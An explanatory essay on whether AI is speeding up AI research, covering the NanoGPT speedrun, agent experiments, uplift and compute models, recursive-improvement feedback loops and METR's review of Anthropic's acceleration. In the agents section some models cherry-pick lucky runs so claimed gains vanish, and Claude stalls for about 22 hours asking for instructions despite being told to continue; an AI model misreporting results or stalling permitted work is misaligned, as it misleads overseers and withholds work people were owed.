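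Suppose each idea changes a system's performance by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero. A laboratory can run 100 trials. If it runs them all at once and keeps the best, it can expect a gain of about 2.5 standard deviations. If it runs ten, adopts the best and tests the next ten on the improved system, each round adds about 1.54 standard deviations, and ten rounds add about 15.

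| Rounds | Trials per round | Expected gain per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.51 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.97 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.40 | 40 |

(In the last row, the laboratory keeps a change only if it helps.)

Extra trials in the same round add little because the best of n draws grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). Doubling the trials per round from ten to twenty raises the total by 21%, while doubling the number of rounds doubles it. Ten rounds of ten trials yield a total of 15.4 standard deviations, and the laboratory would need about 10^53 trials to match that in a single round.

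The calculation assumes that the trials in a round are alternatives, so the laboratory can adopt only one. If the trials change separate parts of the system and their gains add up, the laboratory can adopt every change that helped, and a single round of 100 yields 40, the same as ten rounds of ten. The calculation also assumes that good ideas don't run out. If the possible gains shrink by a fifth with every round, ten rounds of ten yield only 6.9, which is still much more than the 2.5 from a single round of 100.

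The difference is also smaller when breakthroughs are rare. If one idea in 100 is worth a lot and the rest are worth nothing, ten rounds of ten trials find only 1.5 times as much value as one round of 100. If measurement noise is as large as the real differences between ideas, the trial that looks best is worth on average only 71% as much as it would be without noise, however the laboratory arranges its trials.

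In *Accelerating Adaptive Processes* (1995), Kathleen Eisenhardt and Behnam Tabrizi studied 72 product development projects at computer companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Projects finished sooner when their teams went through more versions of the design, tested more, set frequent milestones and had a powerful leader. Involving suppliers, designing on computers and overlapping the stages of development saved time only in mature parts of the industry, where engineers had a clearer idea in advance of what they had to build. Neither extra planning nor rewards for meeting the schedule sped projects up.

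Although each version takes work, teams that made more of them probably finished sooner because early testing let them find mistakes before they had built much on top of them. But the study is observational, so easier projects may instead have left more time for extra versions. It also measures how soon a product was finished, whereas research has no fixed end point.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides an unusually complete history of an experiment loop. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28, and the fastest program wins. Each new record is public, so the next contestant can start from it. METR classified the records in April 2026 in *Notes*, its series of rough research updates. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to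 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The average record made training less than 5% faster.

METR used an AI model to help sort the records by where each idea came from and how hard it would have been to think of. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Origin of the idea | Speed-up | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | 55% |
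| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6× | 14% |

The deepest ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5, while simple and moderately difficult ideas together produced a 21-fold speed-up. One record, for example, gained 30% largely by switching to a newly released software library. But an idea's effect on the contest can understate its value. Muon, the optimiser that Moonshot later used at large scale, came from the third record.

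Progress slowed once contestants had caught up with published research. Training time fell about fourteenfold in the first eight months, then by another 57% in the fifteen months to April 2026. Runs were much shorter by then, so waiting for them can't have been the main limit. Two of the most active contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

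METR estimates that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work in the later period, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The two contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58% to match what the contestants remembered. The 16-hour figure leaves out both earlier research by others and the contestants' general thinking, which one of them put at about 500 hours.

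The effort needed for a 1% improvement hardly changed as the speedrun's training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Ideas therefore didn't become noticeably harder to find over that range, unlike in the 43 years of chip research that Bloom and his colleagues studied. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

### Agents on the speedrun

An AI agent can run experiments day and night. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training program, trains a small model for five minutes, keeps the change if the loss falls, and repeats. Karpathy ran it on nanochat, his small language-model project, where the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Their gains added up and carried over to a larger model, cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02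 hours to 1.80.

Agents have found the heavily optimised NanoGPT program harder to improve. By April 2026, four of the 77 records credited an agent alongside a person. One agent noticed, where people had not, that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. However, METR judged none of the four ideas deep.

METR then gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each, including the cost of computing, to improve the March record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but they had picked out lucky results, and the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real gains of about 1.5% and 1%. METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%.

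The agents were still cheaper for small budgets because they made their easiest gains early. METR calculates that Opus 4.8 was ahead of people up to a budget of about $3,300. That limit falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the changes, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs".

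The AI company Prime Intellect ran larger tests on a separate track of the speedrun, where contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps and can change little besides the optimiser and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May. The best run reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

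However, the agents built their best programs from other contestants' proposals. Claude found one of the most important ideas only because the researchers had restarted it, which led it to fetch the latest proposals. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The agents also wasted time. In its first session, Claude sat idle for about 22 hours because it kept stopping to ask for instructions, even though it had been told to carry on.

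Prime Intellect cut off internet access for its next experiment to rule out direct copying. The results, published in August as *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, cover 153 runs by 18 models, with each run using eight H200s. The runs started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the claimed human record was then 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap, and Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. Both figures are from the model's best of several runs, and two runs of the same model could differ by about 54 steps after a day.

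These results weaken the objection that agents can only copy, but don't remove it. The models could still draw on research they had seen in training, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. In less than nine days, Fable 5 made a larger improvement than the May agents had made with access to other people's latest work. About half of that improvement came in the first 24 hours, which suggests that returns fall as an agent keeps working on the same program.

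Most models found similar ideas, so the differences came mainly from how they ran the loop. Weaker models rejected an idea after a single run, or because of a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the program changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. The simple model of independent gains doesn't account for such pairs.

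Much of the noise between runs comes from the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting parameters and other chance elements. Some agents discovered that they could detect smaller differences between two programs, with the same amount of computing, by testing both with the same seed. This made each round more informative but not faster.

### When only part of the work speeds up

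Even an agent that does its own part instantly can't make a whole project instant. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the work that takes up half of a project's time becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the same argument in 1967 about computers with several processors.

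| Share of the work affected | That share 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |

The same thing happens inside programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, sped up an important piece of Gemini's code by 23%, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, according to the announcement quoted in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026). By the formula, that code had taken up about 5% of the training time.

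In OpenAI's own data, the improvement is uneven across research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

| Tasks given to agents | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
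| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

If agents did 46% of all the work and people spent no time on that part, the whole job would take 54% as long, a speed-up of about 1.9 times. The real speed-up could be smaller, because people have to check the results and clean up after failures, or larger, because a partly successful agent can still save time. The percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure the share of all research that agents could do.

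OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI had much more computing power by then. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to increase as fast as these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

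The heaviest users of AI agents at OpenAI run up bills as high as $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This spending shows how much researchers value the agents, but not how much the agents speed up research.

### From more code to more research

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output, as if they did everything that much faster. In a post listed in METR's *Notes* for July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer it from a single figure reported by Anthropic, that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

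Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time on code and that AI had sped up only the coding. In a standard economic model, research output is then proportional to the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code therefore multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

The speedup barely depends on how well code can replace other work. Economists measure how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the elasticity is the percentage by which people increase its use relative to the other. The table shows the results of Kwa's formula for three elasticities.

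| Elasticity between code and other work | Code written per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

If the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers switch to other work as soon as faster coding frees up time. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. If the elasticity is high, part of the extra code came from researchers spending more time on it, so coding itself sped up less. A higher elasticity therefore makes extra code more useful but implies a smaller coding speedup, and these two effects nearly cancel.

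The estimate is much more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's AI-written code takes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and half of it is barely useful, the real increase is 2.7-fold and the uplift is only 1.6. People may also write extra code because coding has become fun or because managers count it. Kwa considers these objections plausible but still puts the uplift at about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

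In other sciences, AI often speeds up steps other than the slowest one. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that would leave time for about 18% more work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

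A growing backlog can slow learning down even when every step becomes faster, because new hypotheses wait longer to be tested. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten, and AI raises these numbers to 15 and 11. The laboratory now runs 10% more tests, but its backlog grows by four hypotheses a month. After a year 48 are waiting, and if the laboratory tests them in order, a new one waits more than four months. The laboratory can avoid this delay by testing the most promising hypotheses first, if it can tell which they are.

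Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that much of the testing happens at a laboratory bench, where AI helps less. By contrast, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Mihai Codreanu, who helped lead the survey, told Gamble for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that discovery is still limited by the tasks AI "may not yet be very good at."

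### Computing power as the limit

AI researchers test their ideas on computers, so laboratory work doesn't delay them, but they do compete for chips. In the speedrun, the two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. When METR had agents do the same work, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents used their chips inefficiently. Experiments take up a larger share of the budget as thinking becomes cheaper.

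An incident at OpenAI suggests that researchers there also wait for chips. In August 2026, new security restrictions reduced the company's chip allocation for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that work on other models expanded to use about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run.

A large uplift to researchers can therefore produce a smaller increase in the overall pace of research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that the pace may grow roughly as labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Kwa's uplift of 2.8 would then speed up research by a factor of 1.8 if computing power stayed the same. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution fell well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

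The gain from adding labour to a fixed stock of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. The next table assumes that labour and chips matter equally at the start and that labour then grows tenfold.

| Elasticity between labour and computing | Increase in research effort from ten times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8× |
| 1 | 3.2× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58, which would mean that labour can largely replace computing. Another gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and would suggest that labour can hardly replace computing at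 all.

The version that gives 2.58 uses computing power itself as the input to research. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used far more of it per employee. In the model, this strong response to prices implies that companies could easily substitute computing power and labor for each other.

The other version counts how many experiments near the size of its largest models a company can run. This number is proportional to K/M, where K is the company's research computation and M is the computation used to train its largest models. M grew faster than computing became cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't replace these experiments with labour.

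Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the version based on large experiments, because it fixes the number of those experiments in advance. Training computation also ends up on both sides of the equation, which leaves little for prices to explain. The higher estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate computing costs, and drops to 0.89 when they use a different method.

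The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small models, extra labour helps a lot, as it did for the contestants in the speedrun. But improvements such as the transformer help mostly at large scale, so researchers could miss them in small experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's model also allows for diminishing returns when more people or agents work in parallel, though they did not estimate their size. For example, if progress grew with the 0.6 power of research effort, ten times the effort would bring only about four times the progress. Running ten times as many agents therefore speeds up research less than making each one ten times as fast.

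### Are discoveries coming faster?

If AI has made research much faster, discoveries should be arriving more often. In an August 2026 check for METR, Cunningham and Rush looked for such an increase in every public series of discoveries they could find. AI agents collected the data, so some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could use. People reported 39 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. In the file-transfer program cURL, the number rose from nine to 36 by late June. The number that attackers exploited grew much more slowly, and most of the new cURL flaws were minor.

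Mathematics showed some acceleration, but the researchers had trouble measuring it. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main public archive of papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers on the same archive didn't seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Solutions to famous problems are better evidence, and by August AI had helped to solve three from well-known lists.

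Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven data series that track improvements in algorithms, including the NanoGPT speedrun. Stockfish, an open chess program, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign that the gains were speeding up. In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

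The difference may arise partly because many agents can look for vulnerabilities at once, and every flaw they find counts. Mathematicians can also divide a list of problems among many agents. In the optimisation contests, each record has to improve on the last, so extra agents add less. Cunningham and Rush suggest other explanations, including that people have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities and that models are better at it.

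Better algorithms may also be arriving faster inside AI companies, where the public can't see them. Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 helps outsiders develop frontier models. Unpublished algorithms may partly explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026. Six months later, Cunningham and Rush found no such change in the public contests.

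## Can each generation make the next one arrive sooner?

AI already does part of the research behind the next AI. If a better model speeds up that research, its successor should arrive sooner and speed it up again. People were working out where this could lead long before machines could do research.

### The shrinking interval

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of prediction, turned the idea into equations in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He assumed that computing improves faster when more researchers work on it. Once machines can do the research, a fixed yearly budget buys more machine researchers as computers get cheaper, and the added researchers make computers cheaper still. In his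 equations, computing power per dollar becomes infinite on a finite date, though he expected physical limits to prevent this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a shorter version in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then take over the work of improving computers. The first doubling takes two years. The computers doing the research are now twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with all the doublings fitting into four years.

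The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), distinguished machines that think faster from machines that think better. An explosion in how well machines think requires the extra assumption that a given increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If returns diminish, the improvements can shrink with each generation until progress stops.

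The arithmetic is a geometric series. If the first interval lasts 12 months and each later one is 0.8 times as long as the one before, the total is

12 + 9.6 + 7.7 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

so endless generations arrive within five years. But any fixed minimum interval removes that limit. If no generation can take less than a month, the first twelve arrive in 56 months and the rest come monthly. There have been 16 generations after five years and 76 after ten, which is a lot, but not an infinite number.

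Performance could also level off even if new generations kept arriving forever. If the first generation doubles performance and each later one multiplies it by the square root of the previous factor, the total improvement never exceeds fourfold.

### Three loops

How short the interval between generations can get depends on what the AI is improving. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation, distinguish feedback through software, chip technology and chip production.

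| What AI improves | Typical delay now | What remains if all the thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including training methods and data | weeks to months | experiments, training runs and tests |
| Chip designs | two to three and a half years | about a year of fabrication, testing and integration |
| Chip factories and their equipment | several years | construction, installation and learning to make chips with few defects |

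The shortest software cycles are those that need no new model. For example, an agent that writes a faster training program can use it the same day. Pretraining takes much longer because each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced. More chips make each step faster, but only until the chips spend most of their time exchanging data. If a step then takes five seconds, a run of 500,000 steps lasts about 29 days, however many chips the laboratory has.

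A better chip design also has to reach enough data centres to matter, but at the current rate of sales growth, new chips can make up half of all computing power within a year. Factories take longer to build, about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to estimates by Exyte, a company that builds them. The manufacturer then adjusts the production process and waits months for each batch of wafers to see the results.

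AI could therefore greatly speed up software progress before it has much effect on the supply of chips. Whether it can keep doing so depends on how quickly software improvements become harder to find.

### A reproduction number for research

Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each infection causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a similar question about improvements to AI. Progress is self-amplifying if each improvement causes a larger further improvement through AI's part in research. His reproduction number is

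R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a unit of extra capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives evaluation and training to reach the next system, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose that an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, that 60% of this gain reaches the next system, and that further progress becomes 4% harder. Then R is 0.10 × 0.6 / 0.04, or 1.5.

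To see what the length of the cycle does, imagine that a laboratory gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Call its lead ξ. The lead changes at the rate

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vσR ξ(t − τ)

where v is the speed of progress and τ is the feedback delay, from an improvement to its effect on research. The first term is the lead fading, because a laboratory that is ahead faces harder problems. The second is the benefit of the lead it had one delay ago. If R is exactly 1, a constant lead makes the two terms cancel, whatever v and τ are. If R is above 1 the lead grows, and if R is below 1 it fades. More researchers or a shorter cycle can't change which of these happens unless they also change R.

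A lead can grow at most R-fold per cycle, so the delay limits how fast it grows. The limit over a year is R^(1/τ), the same formula that converts a gain per generation into a yearly pace. The table gives solutions to the equation for R = 1.5.

| Yearly rate at which a lead would fade without feedback (vσ) | Yearly growth of the lead, six-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20× | 1.24× |
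| 2 | 1.53× | 1.80× |
| 10 | 1.97× | 3.24× |
| Upper limit | 2.25× | 5.06× |

Halving the delay hardly helps when research is slow, because the laboratory is mostly waiting for ideas. As research speeds up, the laboratory comes to wait mostly for the next model, and the delay becomes the main constraint. With R at 0.9, a shorter delay would only make leads shrink sooner.

In practice R and τ may not be independent. A laboratory that shortens its cycle by rushing evaluation could let faults into the next model, which would lower χ. Burtsev notes that review and experiments can also become bottlenecks as AI produces more research.

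He simulates several cases with a six-month delay. Capability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1, and he places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Progress gets harder as capability nears the limit, so R eventually falls below 1 in every case.

| Potential feedback, a | R at the start | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
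| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

None of these is a forecast, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and nobody has measured *a*. In the third row, R rises as more of the gains get through, peaks at only about 1.06, and then falls, yet feedback still nearly halves the time to AGI and cuts the later interval by more than 80%. Even in the second row, where R never gets near 1, feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Whether R crosses 1 therefore matters less than the comparison with epidemics suggests.

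Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number (R) of 0.7, and each passes on improvements worth 0.4 to the other. Their combined R is 1.1, so improvements can amplify across the pair even though neither laboratory could sustain this alone. Secrecy would weaken this effect, while published research and staff who change jobs would strengthen it.

### Measuring the loop

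Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a similar threshold using quantities that economists try to measure. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it, because each link passes on a proportion of what it receives. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is

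(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. The paper assumes that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. It measures capability with Epoch AI's ECI, on which a 1% gain in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so the last elasticity in the equation is 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

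To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when the benefit to engineers was unclear, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that is right, productivity rose by only 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The loop's strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, so the paper concludes that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

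A feedback loop with a strength well below 1 can still speed up progress. If staff and chips grow steadily and the loop's strength, p, stays constant, the model's equations imply that algorithms eventually improve 1/(1 − p) times as fast as they would without the loop. With p at 0.56, they improve 2.3 times as fast. The growth rate levels off at this higher value instead of rising without limit.

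The result is also sensitive to its inputs. The paper lists other estimates of algorithmic progress, including one of tenfold a year for pretraining and post-training together. The fourfold figure applies to labour, but research also needs computing power. If labour makes up only half of research effort, fourfold labour means about twofold effort. The next table applies these alternatives, keeping the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

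| Yearly algorithmic progress | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength if research effort rose 4-fold | If it rose 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

One plausible change raises the feedback above 1 and another brings it back below, so I wouldn't rely much on the conclusion that it was below 1. That conclusion has some support, though, because getting above 1 required both fast algorithmic progress and a generous reading of what staff reported.

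The paper's other models show how the loop could weaken. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computation, training becomes only twice as efficient, so progress speeds up briefly and then stalls. And if the best new algorithms help only in larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips eventually stops benefiting from them.

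Revenue can create another feedback loop. A company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips, which lets it train an even better model. This can happen without better chip designs, though it is easier for a single company than for the whole industry, which has to wait for factories. AI may also get better at research without getting much better at other work, in which case algorithms could improve faster with little effect on the wider economy.

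### Does retraining stop the acceleration?

In the software loop, a laboratory usually has to train another model to benefit fully from new pretraining methods, and thinking faster doesn't directly shorten that step. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for Forethought, Davidson concluded on theoretical grounds that retraining slows an acceleration but doesn't prevent one, because a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs.

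A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and g its growth rate. Suppose that AI does all the research, that progress grows with the λ power of research effort, and that it becomes harder with the β power of A. Without retraining,

g ∝ A^(λ − β)

so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Now suppose that when progress becomes twice as fast, the laboratory makes its runs half as long to keep up. Each run then delivers half the computation, and the models are weaker researchers than they could have been. Effective research effort becomes proportional to A/g instead of A, which gives

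g ∝ A^((λ − β)/(1 + λ))

Retraining doesn't change the threshold, but it makes the exponent smaller. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of A would raise the pace by 15% without retraining and by 9% with it.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model that starts from a training run of realistic length. In that model, retraining slows the acceleration far more, making it take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if it lasts 30.

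The two results differ because the theory describes training runs that already suit the pace of research and shorten as it speeds up, while the spreadsheet starts from today's runs. If automated research doubled software efficiency every month, a model finishing a 100-day run would be using methods about ten times less efficient than the latest ones. After a 30-day run, they would be about half as efficient. The laboratory has to use its early gains to shorten its runs, and until it does, the AI systems doing the research are out of date.

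The largest runs probably still take around three months, so the 100-day case is closer to current practice. Laboratories can reduce the penalty when an improvement works on an existing model, but a new architecture often doesn't.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Outsiders got their best evidence of feedback in November 2026, when METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal benchmark scores, computing use and staffing (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

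The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Its growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR included models that Anthropic had never released and dated each from the day most employees could use it. This avoids mistaking a change in how long a company holds models back for a change in how fast it improves them.

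| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of questions that its best models can't answer, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

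Public data give some independent support, since Anthropic's best released models also improved about 1.7 times as fast on Epoch AI's index after August 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule out that reading.

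METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not among them. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told it they had seen "signs of life".

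Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so it wouldn't necessarily make the case much stronger. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for future access.

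### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic publicly stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same report expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that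 they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

In the filings for its stock market listing, Anthropic first warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Cotra interprets METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

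A doubling in the overall pace of progress isn't proof that progress is self-amplifying. Training computation was still growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates they had to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. A steady feedback loop with a strength of 0.60 to 0.67 would be enough to produce that speedup in the long run, and its growth rate would then level off. Faster gains also don't have to shorten generations, because Anthropic could use the acceleration to make each model a bigger improvement instead of releasing models more often.

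### How much of it is AI?

Cotra calculates that if labour and computing power matter equally to finding better algorithms, the doubling requires labour to increase by the square of the speed-up, or roughly 4 to 9 times after allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a still larger boost to keep up the pace after several months. She puts the total boost at about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times from using internal models.

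That is far more than the uplift of about 2.5 that Kwa, her colleague at METR, estimated for the second quarter of 2026. Uplift may have grown several-fold in half a year, or the acceleration may be smaller. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, the same calculation implies that algorithms improved 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, labour would then have risen 2.6- to 3.2-fold, which is much closer to Kwa's estimate.

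Researchers may also have had more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but most research computing goes to other runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. Counting this additional computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

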